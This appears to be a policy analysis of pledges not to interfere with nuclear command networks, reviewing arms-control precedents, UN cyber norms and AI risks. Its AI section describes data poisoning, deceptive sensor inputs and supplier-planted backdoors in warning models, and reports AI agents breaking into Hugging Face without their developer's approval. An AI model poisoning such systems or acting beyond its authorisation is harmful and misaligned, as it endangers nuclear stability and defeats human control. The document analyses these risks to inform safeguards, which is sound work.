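Those who consider verification essential argue that a government should not give up a capability in return for a promise it cannot check. Borghard and Lonergan think cyber arms control agreements are unlikely to form if governments cannot detect cheating. Some American politicians also insist on enforcement. FAS quotes members of the House Armed Services Committee who said in 2023 that agreements with Russia that cannot be enforced "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". They were objecting to the extension of New START, even though inspections, data exchanges and satellites were used to verify it, so a pledge on NC3 would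 not satisfy them.

Others think this asks too much. Andrew Futter, a British political scientist who took part in NTI's talks with the Russian experts, argues that arms control is "not simply about legally binding, verifiable treaties between states". In a passage quoted in the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, he includes any measure that reduces the incentive to start a conflict, limits the damage or improves stability. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) suggests that governments first build an incomplete verification system for AI, designed so that they can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The same approach could work for nuclear command systems. Two governments could begin with notification and agreed formats for logs, and leave joint investigations until relations improved.

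The two camps partly want different things. Some governments want to know whether their partner is complying, but in the example, detecting no violations tells them very little about that. If a government only wants to discourage cheating, its partner needs to expect a worse outcome from cheating than from complying.

The example gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to deter cheating. A partner that cheats has a 20 percent chance of being blamed each year, while one that complies still has a 5 percent chance. Cheating therefore adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty would have to be worth more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times what the partner gains from a year of cheating. Cutting false accusations to 1 percent would lower this to about 5.3 times. Raising detection to 50 percent would lower it to about 2.2 times, so better detection would do more to deter cheating.

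How much verification a state needs also depends on what it gives up. Scrapping missiles under a treaty leaves a country weaker if the other side secretly keeps its own. But a country that promises to stay out of a rival's NC3 can still defend its own network as fully as before, so a rival that cheats gains little more than it could have without the pledge. The honest party loses its access to the rival's network, and that loss would probably be greater for the United States than for China. If Washington discovered that Beijing had cheated, it could resume its own operations, but it might need years of reconnaissance to regain the access it had given up.

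## Do promises that cannot be verified restrain states?

Even with these measures, nobody could fully verify a non-interference pledge, so its value depends partly on whether governments keep promises that their rivals cannot properly check. Several past agreements resemble such a pledge in some respect. A few have lasted for decades, one through fighting between the parties. Others failed within a few years or never took effect.

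### A duty to report interference

The closest existing rule is in an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. During the SALT arms control talks, the two delegations found that both governments worried about accidental nuclear war, and they set up a working group on what each should tell the other after an incident. The U.S. Department of State reproduces the resulting text in *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with these systems or related communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

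Article 3 does not limit "interference" to any particular method, so malware in a warning centre would seem to count, although the negotiators almost certainly did not have it in mind. But the article only requires the victim to report interference, and nothing in the agreement forbids the other side to interfere. Article 3 also does not cover the links that carry a launch order, and the victim decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

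Neither party can check whether the other is keeping a promise to report intrusions, because a government that finds an intruder and says nothing looks the same from outside as one that has found nothing. An early test of whether states would notify each other was not encouraging. After a training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev sent Jimmy Carter a private complaint, which the United States later declassified. The press had already reported the error, but Washington had apparently not told Moscow about it. Washington may have thought it owed no notice because the missiles on NORAD's screens did not exist.

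Article 4, which requires advance notice of some missile launches, has a better record. The two countries extended it in 1988 to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. Satellites can detect the launches, so a missing notice would be obvious and sending one reveals little. Reporting an intruder, by contrast, reveals to a rival a weakness it might not have known of.

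The 1971 agreement has no end date, and Article 7 provides for consultations on how to apply and amend it. The United States and Russia could therefore agree, without negotiating a new treaty, that Article 3 covers malware. China is not a party, so it would need a separate arrangement.

A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union comes closer to a ban. It requires their armed forces to prevent several "dangerous military activities", including interfering with command and control networks in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. But it applies only in peacetime and only to forces operating near each other. A hacker in Moscow who copied data from a command post in Nebraska would not violate it, because the hacker would be too far away and would have done no damage.

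### Leaving satellites alone

The closest precedent in form for a non-interference pledge is the ban on interfering with "national technical means", the satellites and other remote sensors that each side used to check the other's compliance. The ban first appeared in the SALT agreements of 1972, and later treaties, including New START, repeated it. Each side also promised not to hide its weapons in ways that impeded this checking.

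The owner of a satellite can usually tell when it stops working properly, but not always why. In late 1975, intense infrared light from Soviet territory dazzled American early-warning satellites, and journalists accused Moscow of attacking them with lasers. American analysts concluded that the light came from large fires at broken gas pipelines. They had time to investigate because it was peacetime and nothing else pointed to an attack.

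In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of encrypting missile test data it was supposed to leave readable, but both sides largely left each other's satellites alone. Each depended on its own satellites to watch the other's missiles and could have retaliated in kind. Interference would also have endangered treaties that both wanted to keep.

New START's ban on interfering with monitoring satellites lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. Similar bans ended with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has a similar clause and renews every five years unless a party objects, but it protects only the means of monitoring nuclear tests. No arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow now generally protects the satellites that watch missile forces, although Crawford's code would restore the ban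 as a political promise.

These bans also protected sensors only as tools for checking a treaty, so they could cover a warning satellite that also observed missile tests, but not a command post or a communications link. A satellite's owner often notices interference at once, but software that copies data from a network may go unnoticed for years.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the two navies promised to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or forbid surveillance, so a ship could still follow a rival's aircraft carrier if it did so safely.

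Under the agreement, naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. By American accounts, serious incidents became less common, though they did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea, but the agreement remained in force.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's American and Russian experts wanted a similar arrangement under which the two countries' armed forces would notify each other of cyber exercises. American diplomats had proposed something like this by 2017, and Vladimir Putin recommended it in September 2020.

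The comparison with ships at sea is weakest on the point that matters most for compliance, which is seeing what the other side does. A captain can see which ship has come too close, read its flag and film its actions, but a network operator who finds malware can't directly observe who put it there or what they did. The yearly review could still work for NC3. Technical officers who already knew one another might find it easier to discuss an unexplained intrusion, and a regular meeting would let them raise small problems before they became urgent.

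### Nuclear sites on a list

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India might bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each promised not to take part in or encourage any action meant to destroy or damage the other's reactors, fuel plants or stores of radioactive material. They have exchanged lists of these sites, with coordinates, every 1 January since 1992, most recently in 2026.

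India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, but neither inspects the other's sites. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list of facilities, yet the agreement survived, so even an incomplete list may be useful. A damaging attack on a listed site would be hard to hide, and because the two neighbours are hostile, the other country would be an obvious suspect.

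The agreement has also lasted through war, unlike most of the other promises here. The two countries fought at Kargil in 1999 and again in May 2025, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site. But in 2025 Indian missiles hit Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The agreement does not cover command posts, so the strike did not break it, though it landed near the kind of target that a nuclear-armed government most fears an enemy will attack.

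The promise covers "any action" aimed at damage, so it presumably prohibits a cyberattack that wrecks a reactor but not spying on one. Chatham House (2024) concludes that existing international law already requires states to refrain from cyber operations against civil nuclear facilities elsewhere too, partly through treaties specific to the nuclear field. A civilian reactor is therefore better protected on paper than the network that controls a country's nuclear missiles.

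### A data centre that never opened

The Joint Data Exchange Center, agreed in June 2000, would have required the United States and Russia to do more than promise not to do something. They would have had to run a permanent joint military operation, which they had never done before. The centre was also meant to store advance notices of missile and space launches. When the two presidents tried to revive it in 2009, they hoped it would become the basis for a system that other countries could join.

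A temporary version had worked only months before the agreement. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers watched warning data alongside Americans at a base in Colorado, because both governments feared that computers unable to handle the new date might produce false alarms. The centre closed after a few weeks, when the danger had passed.

The two projects had much the same purpose, but in 1999 both governments feared a particular fault on a known date. The permanent centre had no such deadline, so disputes over taxes, liability and missile defence could delay it for years. Its failure is weak evidence about whether governments keep promises of restraint, but it shows that shared concern about false warning may not be enough to get a joint institution built.

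### The pledge not to steal trade secrets

The closest cyber precedent between two governments is the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber theft. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Officials were to meet regularly, but the agreement included no inspections. The United States had been preparing sanctions before Xi's visit, which gave China a reason to agree.

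Theft seems to have fallen. In 2016 the security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it linked to China and found a marked decline. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over officials who hacked for private gain, and the United States had just indicted five Chinese officers. Some of the hackers may also have become harder to detect.

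By November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency had publicly accused China of breaking the pledge. The following month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign to steal business secrets. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the high-level cyber meetings had stopped.

The 2015 pledge was easier to assess than a pledge on NC3 would be, because security companies see inside the networks of many victims and publish what they find. An intrusion into nuclear command would probably stay secret. The 2015 pledge also depended on the purpose of the theft, which is hard to prove. A rule against any entry into NC3 would avoid that problem. The pledge may have reinforced a decline already under way, but the evidence does not show that it caused one.

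### What the UN norms protect

Experts appointed by 20 governments, including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but India and North Korea), drew up the UN's 11 voluntary norms. The United States had promoted the norms on critical infrastructure, according to *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015) from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The main one is norm (f) in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under it, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that breach their international legal obligations and either deliberately damage critical infrastructure or hinder its use in providing "services to the public".

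Whether the norm covers NC3 depends first on what counts as critical infrastructure. United Nations guidance, issued by a later expert group in 2021, leaves each state to decide. Its examples are all civilian, such as hospitals, power, water, banking and elections, but states may designate other infrastructure. A government could therefore declare its nuclear command network critical. The words "services to the public" are an obstacle, although they may apply only to the second half of the norm, in which case the norm might still cover deliberate damage to a military network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts read the commitment as one about civilian infrastructure, which is the more natural reading.

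Even on the broader reading, the norm would add little for NC3. It covers only activity that already violates international law, and according to the 2015 report, voluntary norms are not meant to prohibit otherwise lawful action. Disrupting an enemy's military command network can be lawful in wartime, and a peacetime intruder who copies data or leaves dormant malware has not yet damaged or impaired anything. For the same reason, Volt Typhoon's years of access to American infrastructure arguably did not break the norm, although the access alarmed Washington. The norm probably helps NC3 most by covering the civilian power and telecommunications on which nuclear command partly depends.

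The norm's record is also discouraging. A group of experts, including one from Russia, wrote the norm, and on 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the group's report. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

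The 2021 guidance contains a procedure that might be more useful in a crisis. A state affected by a wrongful cyber operation should notify the state from whose territory it seems to come, and that state should acknowledge receipt and make reasonable efforts to help establish the facts. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting its claims, and sending one does not by itself mean that the sender holds the recipient responsible. A government could use the same rules to report malware in its nuclear command systems, which would reduce the risk that a reply would be taken as a confession.

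### Eleven sessions without a new norm

A working group open to all UN member states discussed the norms from 2021 to 2025. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reviews the group's debates. Delegations spoke on the norms more than 800 times in 11 sessions. No state explicitly opposed the 11 existing norms, but states could not agree on any new ones.

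The main dispute was whether to write new rules or apply existing ones. Russia and six other states, including North Korea, proposed a binding convention. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit states with more advanced cyber capabilities. Canada, Germany, the United States and others replied that the real problem was that states did not comply with the norms they had already accepted. If they are right, a treaty would not help much unless it reduced the incentive to break it. But their argument also weakens the case for voluntary norms, since the breaches they complain of happened under those norms.

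The delegations also disagreed on how to establish a breach. Cuba, China and Pakistan favoured an international body to attribute cyber operations, while other governments insisted that each state had the right to reach its own conclusions. The final report omits this debate. Its main practical tool is a checklist, not yet final, of steps that states can take to carry out the norms. States fill it in by reporting on their own laws and procedures, so it cannot show whether they are hacking anyone else.

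Delegations also discussed which kinds of infrastructure deserve special emphasis. Kastelic lists health care, elections, civil aviation and the technical core of the internet, but not military command. The omission is unsurprising because most UN members have no nuclear weapons, and those that do are reluctant to discuss their command systems in public.

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an organisational session in March, a first full session on 20–24 July and meetings of two specialised groups on 7–11 December. One group, led by Australia and Egypt, deals with threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with helping states build their defences. In July, governments discussed ransomware, undersea cables, satellites and the use of hackers as proxies, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of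 International Security* (2026). Its summary does not list nuclear command among the main threats. According to Kommersant, Russia wanted to add the "militarisation of the private sector", arguing that large technology companies now work for armed forces and intelligence services.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) predicts that the Mechanism will concentrate on applying existing norms. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the dispute over binding rules has continued. States also vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. The Mechanism will hold a review conference every five years, but it does not face the deadlines that forced its predecessor to agree on a text.

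The working group created a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, and EU Cyber Direct thinks the Global Mechanism could turn it into a working channel for crises. In an NC3 incident, this likely early result could help a government reach the right official in a third country whose computers an intruder had used, but it would not replace a secure line between nuclear commanders.

### Why some promises lasted

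The promises of restraint differ in four ways that seem to matter:

| Promise | Shared fear | Can the other side see a breach? | Routine contact | Cost of keeping it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report interference (1971) | Accidental war | Rarely | Hotline, consultations if both agree | Admitting a weakness | No end date; little public sign of use |
| Ban on interfering with national technical means (1972–2026) | Losing sight of the rival's missiles | Usually | Treaty commissions | Low | Largely kept while the treaties lasted |
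| Incidents at Sea (1972) | A collision that leads to fighting | Yes | Yearly naval review | Low | Fewer serious incidents |
| India–Pakistan nuclear sites (1988) | Attacks on reactors and fuel plants | Yes | Yearly lists | Low | No known attack on a listed site |
| US–China commercial theft (2015) | Little; mainly an American complaint | Often, but late | Meetings that soon stopped | High for China | Theft fell, then returned |
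| UN infrastructure norm (2015) | Some | Damage yes, author often not | Regular UN talks | High in wartime | Many alleged breaches |

Two explanations fit the record best. The three promises with good records required the parties to give up little, and each party could usually notice a breach. Contact alone does not seem to be enough, since the UN norm has had many meetings and many alleged breaches. But contact probably helped the navies deal with incidents that might otherwise have ended their agreement.

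Six cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. Governments also choose which promises to make. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. India and Pakistan might have left each other's reactors alone without a treaty, for fear of fallout and retaliation. If so, their agreement mainly recorded an existing restraint. That can still be useful, because a government that knows its rival shares the restraint has less reason to fear a sudden attack.

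A non-interference pledge would start from a shared fear, since neither side wants a nuclear war by mistake. But breaches would be hard to see. Wilfred Wan, co-author of a UNIDIR study of cyber-nuclear risks, doubts that the cyber equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis would ever play out in public. This secrecy makes it harder to punish breaches and to build political pressure for a pledge.

The pledge's other weakness is that states would have to give something up to keep it, although experts disagree about how much. NTI's experts thought the intelligence was of little value, which would make the pledge easy to keep, while the American experts in the Carnegie–Shanghai study wanted to preserve their options against China. If the American experts' view prevailed in Washington, the pledge would be more like the promise on trade secrets than the one on ships.

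An unverified pledge would probably have the most effect on intrusions that a government does not value much, such as a cyber unit exploring a foreign warning network because it happened to find a way in. Leaders would lose little by ordering such operations to stop. They would be much less likely to give up access that they believed could prevent a nuclear attack, and a rival could not tell whether they had done so.

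## How a norm could cover artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) creates two problems for a norm on NC3. Nuclear-armed states are adding AI to their command systems, where an adversary might mislead it without breaking into anything. States can also use AI to run cyber operations, and an AI system might attack a rival's NC3 without orders. Most of the proposed pledges assume human hackers who enter a protected network, so they fit neither case well.

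### Where AI is entering nuclear command

The United States will probably use AI first in early-warning sensors and in tools that help people make decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials also want AI to help deliver orders quickly and securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance. A mistake could do far more harm in some of these uses than in others, since a bad warning could reach the President while a bad maintenance schedule might ground an aircraft.

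Another use is network defence. In July 2026, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, called for automated cyber defences for military networks in general, because operators could no longer spend "hours to days" working out what an alert meant (Lexington Institute transcript, 2026). In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

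Much less is public about other countries. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. Jiang admits that academic researchers still have a limited understanding of how far any country's military has gone.

It is probably too late for a rule that keeps AI out of NC3 altogether. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a complete ban unrealistic and thinks Washington and Beijing should also consider AI's benefits. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), he suggests that the two governments divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, look for the risks in each, and agree on red lines.

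The United States may not have a process or metrics for assessing even its own proposals to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that participants at an American roundtable that year knew of none, though officials may have classified methods that the participants had not seen.

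### Misleading a model without breaking in

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its behaviour depends on those examples, on the data it receives later and on the people who built it. An adversary could compromise any of these outside NC3.

A warning centre might train a model to distinguish missile launches from forest fires and explosions, using many correctly labelled past recordings. Data poisoning, in which someone alters or mislabels some of those recordings, could teach the model to misjudge one particular kind of event. The centre's tests might miss the problem because ordinary test data would rarely include that kind of event. Jiang lists data poisoning among the ways AI that analyses information could cause misunderstanding and escalation.

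An adversary could instead change what the model's sensors observe. Armies have long used decoys to fool people, but a model may react to details that a person would overlook. An image or signal that seems harmless to an operator could therefore lead the model to a confident wrong answer, even when the sensor, network and model are all working as designed.

Few armed forces will build every model themselves, so someone at a supplier or subcontractor could also alter a model before delivery. The customer's own technicians would then install it. They might find hidden behaviour harder to detect than in ordinary software, because a large model consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read like code. Just Security reports that AI companies have agreed to make their models available on the Pentagon's classified systems, including top-secret ones. This shows how a commercial product can enter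 a secret network with permission, although it does not place commercial models inside NC3.

A shared model could also undermine the American safeguard of having two independent sources of warning, such as radar and infrared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. Now suppose the same model interprets both sources, and a flaw in the model that affects both at once causes 5 percent of each source's false alarms. A double false alarm would then occur about once in 20,000 days, or 55 years. An adversary who knew of the flaw might also be able to trigger a double false alarm on a chosen day.

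Tampering with a warning centre's data or models would be difficult, because an outsider would have to learn or guess which ones the centre used and then predict how the changes would affect a system they could not see. Armed forces also collect much of their warning data with their own satellites and radars, so others have little chance to alter it. Models that analyse news, commercial images and social media for signs of war preparations are more exposed.

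Keeping a person in charge does not remove the danger. NTI (2025) reports a concern among its science advisers that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable. A president who decides alone and calmly can still decide wrongly if the warning came from a poisoned model.

### Wording that covers data, models and suppliers

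A rule that forbids only intrusion into NC3 would miss all of these methods. NTI's pledge would cover a missile contractor as a "known supplier", but probably not a company that labels satellite images and does not know that a nuclear command uses them. Jiang comes closer to covering these methods. He wants the United States and China to explore a commitment not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3, including by data poisoning, though he does not mention suppliers.

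A fuller clause might read:

> No party shall interfere with an AI model that serves another party's nuclear command, control and communications. Interference includes:
>
> 1. altering data, inside or outside the protected network, intending to change what such a model learns or knowing that this is likely;
> 2. sending false signals to a sensor or model to create the appearance of a nuclear attack;
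> 3. copying or altering such a model, or the software and hardware it needs, before or after delivery, including at a supplier or subcontractor;
> 4. helping anyone else do these things.

The first item includes the words about aim and knowledge because models may learn from public material. Without them, a government could break the rule by publishing propaganda that happened to end up in a rival's training data. This wording also makes a breach harder to prove, since investigators would have to show what the government knew.

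The second item forbids a state to simulate an attack but deliberately lets it hide its forces. A ban on all deceptive inputs would outlaw camouflage and decoys. China relies on concealment to protect its mobile missiles and would never agree to make them easier for American models to find. The item would not stop a government from disguising a real first strike, but a government prepared to launch one would be very unlikely to respect it.

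Copying appears in the third item because an adversary could test deceptive inputs on a stolen model until one worked, without alerting the victim. This risk gives supporters of a norm another reason to have it cover espionage. A ban on copying would do little to protect a model that anyone can download, so a government that wanted this protection would have to avoid using publicly available models for warning, or at least alter them substantially.

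Governments would also have to define an AI model. One speaker at CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* on AI in NC3 used a definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. That might include some decades-old software for sorting radar tracks. Such a broad definition does little harm in a rule that protects models from interference, but it would cause prolonged argument in a rule that banned AI from nuclear command.

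Entanglement is a problem for this clause too. An intelligence agency that tampers with a cloud company's products may not know that one of the customers is a nuclear command. Jiang points out that NC3 may be widely distributed and include many civilian and dual-use parts, and he wants the two governments to explore how to tell them apart. In the meantime, a state could reduce its own exposure by training warning models only on recordings it had made itself and keeping one of its two sources of warning free of any shared model. Jiang's suggestion of parallel systems without a single point of failure would have much the same effect.

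### Who may start an attack that AI carries out

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made proposals about the other problem, AI that conducts cyber operations. Both were participants in a long-running Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, and they set out an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

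Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. She argued that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang proposed red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and health care, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

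Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, had suggested a different rule in November 2025, in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The two countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. The three rules treat the same operations quite differently:

| Operation against a rival's NC3 | Sisson | Jiang | Kahl |
|---|---|---|---|
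| AI attacks without a human order | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| An officer orders an attack and AI carries it out | Allowed | Depends on the meaning of "autonomously" | Barred |
| AI copies data and disrupts nothing | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the meaning of "interfere" |
| People attack without using AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Sisson's wording would permit an attack on a nuclear command network as long as a person, even a junior officer, started it. Once the operation was under way, AI could choose the route, the tools and perhaps the next target. If an officer ordered an attack on an air defence network, the AI might follow a shared link into NC3, so a person would have initiated the attack without anyone deciding to attack a nuclear system.

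Two additions to the rule would fix most of this. It could require approval from the head of state or government, as Acton suggested for all operations against NC3. It could also require the AI to stop and wait for fresh approval before entering a protected system. Existing American policy may not require either. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, but the 2023 version of that directive did not apply to cyber capabilities.

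Sisson's rule may be modest because states have to accept it. The American experts in the Carnegie–Shanghai study refused to give up cyber options against China, and her rule would not require them to. It would only prohibit a machine from using those options by itself, and governments have little reason to want machines to do that. Even so, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations as more than the next phase of official talks can reasonably deliver.

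Kahl's pledge is stricter, but it depends on a distinction between human and AI hacking that is disappearing. Hackers increasingly use AI to find weaknesses and write code, and a victim that finds malware usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. An accused government could therefore claim that its hackers had not used AI. A ban on interference by any method, like NTI's, would avoid that argument.

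Jiang's shared definition is meant to keep the two governments from using the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Specialists commonly distinguish a person "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The American officials TWZ quotes want humans to be "in or at least on the loop" in nuclear command. A person on the loop may have no real chance to stop a cyber operation that takes seconds. A useful definition would therefore have to specify what the person must approve, what information they must have and how long they get to consider it.

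Agreeing on shared definitions could take years. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams produced two lists of terms, one American and one Chinese, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The lists help each side understand what the other means, but a treaty or declaration would need one meaning for each term.

The hotline would let a government tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It would probably work too slowly to interrupt two automated systems attacking each other, and China has a record of leaving such calls unanswered. The hotline might still stop officials from adding to the damage afterwards. But blaming an AI system is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Under the norm, a state should remain responsible for what its AI systems do. Before accepting the explanation, the victim could reasonably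 expect the other state to shut the system down and hand over some records.

AI creates another problem for hotlines because it can imitate a voice or an official message. Kahl wants both governments to promise not to fake or manipulate each other's crisis communications, and to agree on ways to verify text and speech. Without such checks, officers might doubt a genuine reassurance during a crisis.

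### Agents without orders and attackers without a treaty

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 without OpenAI's approval. A government could accept Sisson's rule in good faith and break it in the same way. Legally reserving the decision for humans restrains an AI agent only if its operators can confine it to the targets they chose.

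The rule therefore needs an accompanying technical duty. States could promise to limit which networks their agents can reach, to keep a working way to stop them, and to test both before using the agents against any military target. Jiang recommends that the two governments discuss kill switches and testing for military AI, although he treats these as safeguards for AI in general.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also leave out everyone else who can obtain a capable model. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw access. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI how far the best of them lagged behind the best closed models. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where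 the closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A browser is a much easier target than an isolated command network, and an attack on NC3 would also need long reconnaissance and knowledge of unusual equipment. The commercial satellites, suppliers and power companies that NC3 depends on are closer to the browser in difficulty.

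If third parties became more capable, a victim could be less sure that an intrusion came from its opponent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 intrusions a government finds during a confrontation come from its opponent and 10 from anyone else. If the number from others rose fourfold, to 40, the opponent's share would fall to 90 out of 130, or about 69 percent. The victim would have more reason to investigate before retaliating, but a guilty opponent could also deny responsibility more plausibly, which would weaken deterrence somewhat.

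NTI's experts wanted governments to supervise hackers on their own territory, and that would still help. But a government cannot recall an AI model that people around the world have already downloaded. It could only test open models before their release, or use the half-year or so before they match the best closed models to repair the weaknesses those closed models can find.

### Whether AI defences make nuclear command safer

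Some experts think the best answer to attackers who use AI is to give defenders AI too. Sutton expects AI to help the United States find vulnerabilities in its own systems faster. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) argues for integrating AI into NC3 to make it more resilient, although he recognises that digital systems open new vulnerabilities. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* that AI has mostly favoured defenders so far, apart from uses such as phishing and deepfakes.

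Better defences would also make it easier to catch a state that broke a pledge. But Reiner himself expects the defenders' advantage to end fairly soon, as AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. A defensive system also needs broad access to the network it protects, so misleading it could do more harm than misleading a tool with a narrow job. For example, if false signs of an intruder led the system to automatically cut the link to a missile base, it would cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

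Jiang is more worried about responses that reach outside the network. One country's defensive AI might react to suspicious activity by disrupting computers in another country. The second country could take this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened, and both governments might believe they had only defended themselves.

Both risks depend on what the defensive system may do without human approval. Automatic detection and automatic repair of ordinary office computers are fairly safe. A person should have to approve any step that would cut a link for warning data or launch orders, and any action in another country's networks. This would make the defense slower than Sutton wants and give a real intruder a few more minutes. For a network with good backups, that delay is probably less dangerous than a system that can disconnect missile crews during a crisis.

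### What another state could check

Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" for agreements on military AI. The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that does not from the outside. He adds that enough openness to tell them apart could expose weaknesses or help spies. A few things are easier to check than the software itself.

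A government could show that its procedures include a human check. For example, it could publish the rule that an officer must compare a model's warning with the original sensor data, and let foreign visitors watch crews practise this at a training centre. The visitors would learn what crews are supposed to do without seeing a real command post.

Separate hardware is even easier to understand. If the equipment that sends a launch order has no connection to the computers that run AI models, no output from a model can trigger a launch. Where warning data must pass between systems, engineers can install a device that physically carries data in only one direction. A state could demonstrate the design on a replica, but its rival would have to trust that the real system was built the same way and that no connection had been added since.

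Test records could be the most informative of the three. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents describing the testing process, but not the code. The documents could show how many false warnings the testers included and who had to approve the result. A government that had never tested for poisoned data would find it hard to fake convincing records of such tests.

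These checks cannot establish which model is running, because the same computer can run a tested model in the morning and a different one in the afternoon. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that a file is identical to the one the testers approved, but inspectors see only the file that the government chooses to show them. To be sure, they would need continuous access to the computers in the warning centre, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that.

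An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a person exercises judgement or merely approves the model's advice. Sun, also replying to Sisson, warns that in many systems the human role often amounts to formal approval, with little real opportunity to intervene. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* explains how this can happen gradually. As a system becomes more autonomous, its operators choose among options that the machine has already selected, so the machine has made part of the decision before they see it.

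The model might also select options poorly. Jiang cites a study from King's College London in which advanced AI models tended to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. How models behave in a game is weak evidence of how a decision aid would behave, but a leader with minutes to choose may not notice which options the aid has left out.

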